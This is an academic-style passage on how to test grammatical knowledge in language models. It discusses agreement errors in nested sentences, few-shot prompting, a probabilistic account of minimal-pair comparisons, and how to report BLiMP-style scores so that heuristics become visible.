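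The models were nearly perfect on "holds" in sentences of the first type. Adding a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet" sharply raised their error rate. When the phrase was "near the cabinets", the singular subject "man" had plural nouns on both sides, and every GPT-2 model chose the wrong verb more than half the time. The models still did better than chance on "are", which is farther from its subject.

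Agreeing with the nearest noun cannot fully explain this, because that heuristic would also fail on "The key that the men near the cabinet hold", where the GPT-2 models stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues found that these models made more errors with singular subjects in general, so a preference for plural verbs probably contributed. The RoBERTa models failed on both types of sentence.

People do better than chance on such sentences, and Lakretz and colleagues concluded that syntactic processing in transformers is brittle by comparison. In *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, Lampinen (2024) objected that the comparison was unequal. The human participants had completed 40 practice trials and received feedback after every answer, while the models saw each sentence without preparation.

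Lampinen tested Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the same English sentences. Without example sentences in its prompt, it also did worse than chance in two of the hard conditions. He then put two grammatical sentences before each test item, such as "The computer that the children build is fancy". They used different words from the test and had only the shorter kind of nesting. With these, Chinchilla made fewer errors than people in every condition, and with eight examples its error rate was below 10% in all of them.

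Two short sentences can hardly have taught the model how to handle longer nesting, so it must have already learned most of what it needed. Lampinen suggests that the examples signal that correct sentences will follow. Internet text contains plenty of bad grammar, so a model trained to imitate it won't necessarily produce correct sentences without such a signal. Even when the eight examples contained no nested clauses, the model scored well above people in the hardest condition.

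He also explains why examples would help mainly with hard sentences. Suppose a model has a fixed 1-bit preference for "hold" over "holds". In a short sentence, the singular subject favours "holds" by 4 bits, so the model chooses the right verb. In a long one, the subject favours "holds" by only half a bit, so the model wrongly chooses "hold". If examples raise the subject's influence to 2 bits, the model chooses "holds" again. Its accuracy on such sentences could rise from 0% to 100%, even though the subject influenced its choice all along.

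The human results are also less secure than they seemed. When Lampinen reanalysed them, participants were not clearly better than chance the first time they met the hardest structures after practice. The 55 participants each saw the key structure five times, which is too little data to show whether they learned during the experiment. The two studies also used different languages, Italian for the people and English for the models.

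### Why examples may not help a small-corpus model

Lampinen notes that larger models benefit more from examples in the prompt, so the GPT-2 models in the original study might have benefited less than Chinchilla. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla still did better than people, but gained less from the examples than the larger version. A typical BabyLM model has fewer than 150 million parameters and is trained on far less text, so it has less opportunity to learn that earlier sentences indicate what kind of sentence comes next.

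If such a model still failed after eight examples, researchers could not tell whether it lacked the agreement rule or the ability to use examples. Lampinen leaves open whether a model could learn these structures at all from the amount of language a human encounters. Instead of prompting a model, researchers can briefly fine-tune it on simple sentences that fit both the rule and the heuristic, as Wilson and colleagues did with T5. This trains the model on the task without indicating which of the two is correct.

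### What the probability of a sentence depends on

Both kinds of error arise because a model's probabilities reflect much more than grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a theoretical account of when probabilities are still informative. They assume that a speaker starts with a message m and expresses it either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s is then a sum over the messages and the two ways of expressing them:

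P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

They also assume that each message has only one grammatical form and that errors are rare. Suppose speakers make an error with probability ε, and there are K equally likely errors. If s is the grammatical form of a message and s′ is a version with one error, and other messages contribute very little, then

P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) · P(m)

P(s′) ≈ (1 − ε) · (ε/K) · P(m)

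P(s) / P(s′) ≈ K/ε

The probability of the message cancels out in the ratio of the two sentences' probabilities. If ε is 1% and K is 10, then however odd the message is, the grammatical sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, a difference of about 10 bits. This partly answers the complaint that BLiMP's sentences are implausible.

When two sentences express different messages, the difference in how probable the messages are can easily outweigh the effect of grammar. With the same numbers, if the ungrammatical sentence's message is a million times as probable as the grammatical sentence's, the ungrammatical sentence is still 1,000 times as probable overall. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Similarly, a model might give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability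 than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia". Neither result would show that the model lacks the agreement rule.

Because the message affects both sentences of a minimal pair, the account predicts that their log-probabilities are correlated, and that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not in pairs. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested these predictions on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, and found a strong correlation within pairs in both languages. In English, GPT-2 and the largest Llama 3 model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of minimal pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for length and word frequency.

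Vázquez Martínez and colleagues compared groups of eight sentences with the same structure but different words. Within a group, the models' scores varied more than human ratings did. The neural models' scores varied by 0.45 to 0.55 standard deviations, and the human ratings by 0.29. A model that had learned the rule might still show this variation, because different words express different messages.

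The theory assumes that a model has learned a reasonably accurate distribution over sentences. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues considered this assumption safe for transformers trained on internet-scale text, and did not test models trained on small corpora. A model trained on 10 million words has poor estimates for many words, and the errors may not cancel out when the two sentences of a pair contain different words.

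### Judging without a comparison

People can tell that "The moon emerge" is wrong without comparing it to another sentence. In *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024) argue that a model that needs such a comparison to detect an error differs from a human speaker. They object to double standards, where researchers give models tasks that they cannot give people, or score people and models differently. They also argue that if probability reflected grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

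The same researchers had earlier asked three large models directly whether sentences were grammatical. The answers were unstable and nearly at chance. Another team re-evaluated the models, found that they agreed with human judgments on key constructions, and argued that asking them directly was not the best method. Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) responded in *Reply to Hu et al* that applying different standards to people and models leads to overestimating the models.

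Hu, Wilcox and colleagues reply that their theory predicts no threshold, so the lack of one does not count against a model's knowledge of grammar. They add that a direct question also tests whether the model knows what "grammatical" means. A model that had never seen the word could know sentence structure just as well and still be unable to answer. This problem must be worse for a model trained on speech to children.

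Their reply is effective against the demand for a threshold, but it doesn't show that models can judge a single sentence as people can. The objection is therefore strongest against claims that a model judges grammar as humans do. It matters less when researchers compare models trained on 10 million and 100 million words on the same pairs.

The usual pass mark is low, even for comparing models. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) call it "extremely lenient" in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, because a model passes however small its preference for the grammatical sentence is. Reporting the average size of that preference in bits, alongside the percentage of passes, would show whether training on more text had made the preference stronger or had only moved it just past the pass mark.

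### Reporting scores so that a heuristic is visible

The invented table below shows two models with the same average score on 1,000 agreement items. In 100 of the items, the noun nearest to the verb is misleading.

| Model or heuristic | 900 easy items | 100 hard items | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 8% | 89% |
| Model B | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Agree with the nearest noun | 100% | 0% | 90% |

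Model A behaves almost exactly like the heuristic. Model B makes the same share of errors whether or not the nearest noun is misleading, so its errors probably have another source, such as unfamiliar words. Saying that both models "know agreement at 89%" would be wrong about Model A, and the heuristic's average is higher than either model's. Researchers who claim that a model has learned a rule should therefore report its score on hard items separately, along with the score of at least one heuristic on the same items. A 5-gram model trained on the same corpus takes little work to add.

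Researchers should report a score for each paradigm, especially where two paradigms have opposite answers, as with "what" and "that". A stricter method is to count an item as correct only if the model chooses "what" when there is a gap and "that" when there isn't. A model that always prefers one word then scores 0% instead of 50%. Researchers should also report a score for each training run, since models trained on identical data can learn opposite rules.

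The test should combine words and structures in ways the model could not have memorised. New words in a familiar frame are not enough, because a model can learn the frame as a template. For reflexives, the test should include some items where the nearest noun is the antecedent, some where the first noun is, and some where neither is, as in "The girl said that the boy near the women saw himself". If a model succeeded on all of these with words it had seen often, its success would be much harder to explain by a heuristic.

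Whether a model counts as reaching human level also depends on which human score is used. The best BabyLM model scores close to individual human judgments on BLiMP but ten points below the majority judgment, which Bazin and colleagues think may be the more accurate baseline. Neither human score measures how people do on the hard items alone.
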